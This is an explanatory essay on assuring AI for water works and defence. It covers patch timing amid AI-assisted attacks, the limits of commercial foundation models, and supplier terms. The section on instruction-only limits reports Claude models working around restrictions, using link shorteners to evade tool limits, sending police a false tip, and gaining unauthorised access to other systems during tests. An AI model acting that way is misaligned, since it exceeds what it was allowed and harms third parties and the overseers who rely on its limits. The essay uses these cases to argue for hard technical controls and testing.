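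Such a gate is useful for facts a computer can check, such as whether the test set still matches its fingerprint, but it can't determine whether the listed claims cover every way a bad dose could reach the water. It is also an attractive target, since an intruder who controls it can approve a poisoned model. The FBI recommends restricting access to the credentials people use to deploy software, which would also protect the gate.

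The evidence that these systems work is limited. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies and found that existing mechanisms rarely join monitoring, version history, human accountability and compliance evidence into a closed loop. Many of the studies propose an architecture or a prototype, but fewer evaluate one under realistic production conditions. The reviewers agreed only weakly when selecting papers from the full texts (kappa 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement), so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set.

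### How long a patch can wait

Waiting has become riskier since autumn 2026. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers are combining tools built for authorised security testing with cheap open models. The combined tools work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. But the NCSC found that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, and said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are also easy to detect for now, because they generate so much activity.

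The FBI's notice followed on 5 December and describes largely automated campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. Earlier that week, CISA had said that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them on critical infrastructure organisations (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

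This is strong evidence that attacks have become faster and more common, but weaker evidence about chlorine dosing. The technical signs in the FBI's notice mostly concern websites, cloud accounts and login systems rather than industrial controllers. A water works has those systems too, and an intruder may be able to move from them into the plant. There is also some evidence about the controllers themselves. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports tests in which Anthropic's Claude could help develop attack strategies against controllers that water utilities use.

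Owners also have more patches to install. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said at the start of November that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. If the works spent two weeks revalidating each monthly update, it would be testing for about half the year.

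In June, CISA had already shortened the deadlines for US federal civilian agencies to fix security flaws, partly because attackers were using AI. For the most serious flaws, agencies have three calendar days to fix the affected equipment, disable it or remove it from the internet (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). The deadline depends on whether the equipment is publicly exposed, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them (陳, 2026, *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*). Agencies have 14 days, 60 days or until the next upgrade to fix less urgent flaws. The order does not apply to water companies, but its criteria would suit them.

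Faster attacks shorten the acceptable delay for testing a patch. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of introducing a dangerous fault, and testing lowers this to 0.5%, a reduction of 1.5 percentage points. If the chance of a successful attack through the unpatched flaw is 0.03% a day, and an attack would do about as much harm as the fault, testing reduces overall risk only if it takes less than 50 days. If automated tools make a successful attack ten times as likely, the limit falls to five days.

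If disconnecting the vulnerable computer makes an attack a tenth as likely, the engineers have their 50 days again, and the operators dose from the chart in the meantime. A quick comparison of versions finds many of the faults within an hour. Both measures need preparation. For example, a works that has never practised dosing from the chart can't safely disconnect the model for a week.

Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* similarly argues that when control systems can't meet a three-day deadline, the only timeline their owners control is how long the systems stay exposed to the internet. The consultancy's advice is especially relevant to older plants, where a patch may never come. *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a security vendor's study that also found hundreds of industrial water controllers open to the internet. Contractors may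 have connected most of them without the utilities realising.

The daily chance of an attack is the hardest number to obtain. Neither the NCSC's November warning nor the FBI's notice gives a rate for exposed equipment, so the works manager would have to estimate it and revise the estimate with each new warning. A safety case that permits ten days of testing should therefore state its assumed attack rate, so that a reviewer can see when the assumption has failed.

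## Whether bought-in general-purpose models can be assured for one operation

The owners of the water works can retrain the dosing model, compare its versions and count the storms in its data, because somebody built it for their plant. Most operators of critical infrastructure buy AI rather than build it, according to *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026), a paper from techUK, the trade association for British technology companies. Some of the products they buy contain a foundation model, which a company trains on a huge, varied collection of data so that customers can use it for many tasks. Large language models (LLMs), which answer requests written in ordinary language, are the best-known kind.

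In EASA's process, engineers use the ConOps to decide which examples to collect. Buying a general-purpose model reverses this order, because the developer of an LLM finishes training it before the buyer has written a ConOps, and usually without knowing about the buyer.

### Unknown data and general benchmarks

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue against building military systems on commercial foundation models. They regard a model's training data as the specification of its behaviour. EASA takes a similar view, but its applicants can show it their training data. Commercial developers often gather theirs from public web pages and data brokers, so a buyer can seldom find out whether an LLM learned about chlorine from engineering manuals or from a forum full of bad advice.

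Their second objection is that an enemy can query the public model that a military version is based on and, from the answers alone, extract some of its training data or imitate its behaviour. For example, an enemy who suspects that an army translates intercepted messages with a version of a public model could rent that model and look for phrases it mistranslates. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that military AI may need to be insulated from commercial foundation models.

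*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) criticises the evidence that developers offer instead of a specification. A safety case traditionally covers a specific application in a defined operating environment, and a general-purpose model has neither. The paper draws a comparison with aircraft, where authorities approve a particular design against requirements for its use and have no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle. Similarly, a high score on puzzles is poor evidence that a model can sort intelligence reports.

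Even a benchmark that measured the right task might not support the claim. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce an industrial scale that rates protective functions by how often they may fail when needed. The limit is 1% to 10% of occasions at the least demanding level and 0.001% to 0.01% at the most demanding. A function that relied on a model that was right 95% of the time would reach only the least demanding level.

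Developers also use "red-teaming", in which people try to provoke harmful outputs so the developer can improve the safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West object that this doesn't measure harm in a particular use. At the water works, a polite answer with the wrong valve number could be dangerous, and a general search for offensive or illegal answers would not find it.

In their most serious example, they cite reports that Israeli forces in the Gaza war used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications when identifying targets, despite evidence that such models were less accurate in Arabic. Errors can also accumulate when one system's output feeds the next. If transcription, translation and sorting are each right 95% of the time and err independently, about 14% of the results contain an error.

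The two papers' strongest argument is the one about evidence. Khlaaf and her co-authors also say that these networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, a claim that is hard to defend for current models. But a vendor can still supply a more capable model without evidence about the buyer's use. Khlaaf and Myers West want assessments to address specific uses and agreed limits on risk, so their position does not rule out a bought-in model passing one.

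### Narrowing the model to one task

A buyer can try to pass such an assessment by assuring the application instead of the model. Suppose the water works buys an assistant built on a commercial LLM to help the operators and technicians on the night shift find the right passage in 400 approved procedures and manuals. The assistant is not allowed to recommend a dose, and it has no connection to the control network.

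Engineers can enforce most of these limits with ordinary software. A search program gives the LLM only approved documents. The LLM must return a document number and a passage. A few lines of code block any passage that does not match the original word for word, so the operator never sees a chlorine limit that the LLM invented. The LLM could still select a genuine passage about the wrong pump, and engineers can concentrate their tests on that error.

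The process engineer might take 600 questions from old shift logs and mark the right passage for each. If the assistant gets six wrong, its measured error rate is 1%, and the true rate is probably below 2%. At 20 questions a night, a 1% error rate means about one wrong passage every five nights. The owners can judge whether that is acceptable, given that each passage appears under the name of the equipment it covers. They don't need to know anything about the training data to measure the error rate.

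The figure has limits because nobody can define a range for sentences as they can for water temperature. In an emergency, an operator may type half a question or ask about two pumps at once, and the old logs may contain few such cases. CISA notes that LLMs usually have randomness built in, so the same question can produce different answers. The engineers should therefore ask each question several times, but not count the repeats as independent tests.

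This design works because software can compare the output with an original. A summary of 40 intelligence reports has no such original, and an analyst with time to check the summary against all 40 would gain little from it. When safety depends on the LLM being right and nobody can check its output in time, the objections from Khlaaf and Myers West are much harder to rebut.

Narrowing the task also raises the question of whether it needs an LLM. CISA advises owners to consider first whether an established technology would meet their needs. A conventional search engine might find most of the same passages.

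### Official advice on language models and vendors

CISA and its partner agencies warn in the December 2025 guidance on operational technology that AI may be too unreliable to make critical industrial decisions on its own and can fabricate plausible but false answers. They conclude that LLMs and similar AI "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

This is strong advice but not a ban, since the guidance is voluntary. "Almost certainly" also allows for exceptions, though the agencies do not say what would justify one. The sentence covers making safety decisions, so it appears to allow an LLM to inform the person who makes them. But the agencies warn in the same passage that false information given to decision makers can lead to unsafe operating conditions. If an LLM gives an operator the wrong procedure and the operator closes the wrong valve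 as a result, the LLM has contributed to the accident even though the operator made the decision.

The agencies expect plants to use LLMs mainly on business networks, perhaps with data exported from the plant, and to use predictive models closer to the machinery. The assistant fits this description if it runs on an office computer, but it would still need a safety assessment if operators consulted it during alarms.

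Owners may also acquire AI without looking for it, because some industrial devices now have it built in and may need an internet connection to work. CISA advises owners to demand several things from vendors:

- details of the AI features in each product, with a list of its software components and where the vendor hosts the models
- notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
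- a policy on how the vendor may use the plant's data, including for training
- an answer on whether the product can run on site without constant access to the vendor's cloud
- conditions under which the operator can switch AI features on or off

The ability to switch AI off is probably the most useful demand for safety, because it protects the plant even from faults the vendor has not found. The other demands depend on what the vendor knows and how badly it wants the contract. A valve manufacturer may rent its model from a much larger company that tells it very little. CETaS (2024), a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, describes AI supply chains as hard to map, although buyers have to evaluate legal, ethical and security concerns throughout them.

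### Limits that exist only as instructions

Limits matter more when the product is an agent, software in which a model chooses and carries out actions such as opening web pages or running programs. The works might want its assistant to file repair requests as well as find passages. Its engineers could give the assistant a written instruction never to alter the dosing records, or an account without permission to alter them.

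Recent experience with Claude, Anthropic's family of models, is good evidence for restricting the account. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their web-fetching tool.

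Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it sent the police an invented sighting, which they flagged as spam. The list of prohibited actions had a gap, and a written operating domain can have one too.

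Better wording would not fix every problem. Anthropic classes most of the cases as "persistence", according to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). When the model could not finish a task as given, it bypassed the restriction instead of stopping. The tasks were ordinary, such as web searches and data collection, so a plant could not avoid the problem just by keeping its agent away from security work.

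An instruction can also describe a limit that does not exist. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

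An assurance case should therefore not count an instruction as a barrier. Engineers have to remove the agent's ability to take the prohibited action, by every route they can find. The link-shortening cases show why one technical restriction may not be enough. An assistant that cannot open the dosing records, for example, might still reach the same database through a reporting tool.

The works could test this by giving the agent tasks it cannot complete within its limits, such as closing a repair request that needs a supervisor's approval. The testers would count how often it stops and reports the problem. If it stopped in every one of 300 varied tasks, the rule of three would put its rate of working around the limits below 1% for tasks like these. They should run the test on an isolated copy of the system, in case the agent doesn't stop.

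The cases show that this behaviour occurs, but not how often it would occur in a plant. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents. It also thinks that stating the target, the permitted actions and the network boundary more clearly might have prevented some of them. Clear instructions are worth writing because they may reduce how often the agent tests its other limits. But Anthropic also imposed a hard limit by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

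### Asking for evidence before buying

Owners have most influence over a supplier before they sign the contract, so techUK describes the purchasing decision as a valuable governance checkpoint. It recommends evidence suppliers can reuse with several customers, and continuous monitoring instead of one-off assessments. It also wants the government to map where infrastructure operators use AI and who is responsible for it, and to develop criteria for when AI-supported decisions need extra safeguards.

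As an industry body, techUK has an interest in keeping the cost of evidence low for suppliers. It also prefers to leave AI in infrastructure to the existing sector regulators. Reuse is still sensible for some evidence, such as a record of who can alter the model. An error rate that another plant measured on its own questions is much less useful, because the water works has different documents and its operators ask different questions.

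Continuous assurance is particularly important when the supplier hosts the model and can replace it. With 30 days' notice, the engineers can repeat the 600 questions in time, but a new trial with each shift might take six weeks. The contract should set a notice period longer than the slowest test, or let the works keep the old version until that test has finished.

Buyers also have to recognise good evidence. In March 2026, techUK held a workshop for vendors, buyers and lawyers on questions that separate meaningful evidence from marketing language. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* proposes that customers collect a supplier's evidence in a single document, an "AI system card". It acknowledges that suppliers may be reluctant to share all relevant information.

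Independent assessors could help buyers who lack the skills, and DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out the British government's plans to support these assessors. But assessors also know less about a model than its developer does, as techUK notes in its summary of the plans. Imperial College London reports that a lack of in-house knowledge, staff and infrastructure has been one of the most critical barriers to adopting AI in British defence and security.

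Some evidence is available to the supplier but not to its customers. After its security incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found no other case of similar or worse severity. However, many of the records came from tests and training, so they are weaker evidence about how a model behaves in a customer's operation.

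An earlier search of about 141,000 records had also missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic found that incident, which dated from January, only after identifying more records in August. A contract that requires prompt notice will not help until the supplier has noticed the problem. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

### When a supplier's limits conflict with a military operation

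Suppliers also restrict what customers may do with their models, and these restrictions can conflict with a military ConOps. *AI in defence*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives a fictional example. A British defence organisation urgently buys Raven Assist, a tool that sorts sensor data to help analysts identify threats sooner. The supplier's terms prohibit using it to select or guide lethal force, and allow the supplier to suspend the service after a breach.

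At first, analysts use the tool away from live operations. Later, a contractor connects the tool's output to another system, and the supplier learns that the output was one of several inputs to a decision about where to send a drone. The customer says that a human made the decision. The supplier replies that its restriction was meant to keep the tool well away from such decisions.

Both positions are reasonable, and the phrase "no lethal targeting" does not decide between them. The use changed while the model stayed the same, as it would if a manufacturer connected the runway aid to an autopilot. The defence team could have caught this earlier by keeping a list of every system that receives the tool's output and requiring approval for each addition. The team should also treat suspension as a hazard, because every unit could lose the tool at once, possibly during an operation. The team would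 need a fallback that does not depend on the same supplier.

Hogan Lovells recommends that suppliers back important restrictions with technical controls, such as permissions and audit logs, instead of relying on the contract. But a log detailed enough to show how the customer used the tool may also reveal the operation. The supplier and customer could agree on a reviewer with security clearance. Early trials in the Ministry of Defence's AI Model Arena, where suppliers test models against defence uses, may expose some conflicts but cannot resolve those that arise once other systems depend on the tool.

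Some restrictions may be in the model itself. A model trained to refuse questions about explosives might also refuse to translate a captured message about mines. Testers should therefore include such messages in their scenarios and count refusals as failures.

A government may see a foreign company's restrictions as a limit on its sovereignty. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* reports that a March 2026 directive told British departments to prioritise UK suppliers of AI. This may reduce dependence on foreign companies, but a British supplier could impose the same terms, and its nationality is no evidence that its model works. The techUK opinion article *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* argues that a country has no meaningful control over a system it cannot evaluate. The article counts more than 400 AI initiatives in the Ministry of Defence, which would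 need many evaluators.

### What each side has to supply

Neither the supplier nor the operator can complete an assurance case alone. For the assistant at the water works, they would have to divide the evidence roughly as follows.

| Subject | Only the supplier can show | Only the operator can show |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What the model learned from, and who could have altered it | Which questions the shifts ask, and how often |
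| Errors | Failures in its own tests and reports from other customers | What a wrong passage could cause at this plant, and whether tired operators notice it |
| Limits | Which requests the model's safeguards block | What the assistant's account can reach on the plant's network |
| Changes | What differs between two versions | Whether the difference matters for this task |
| Loss of service | When it may suspend or withdraw the model | Whether the shift can work without the assistant |

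If the supplier will not provide its part, the owners can still buy the model, but they should design the system as if the missing answer were unfavourable. For example, if the supplier will not say who could have altered the training data, the engineers should assume that a hidden trigger could make the assistant return any passage in its 400 documents, and look for the most dangerous one. If that is the procedure for bypassing the chlorine analyser, they can remove it from the collection and keep it on paper in the supervisor's office.
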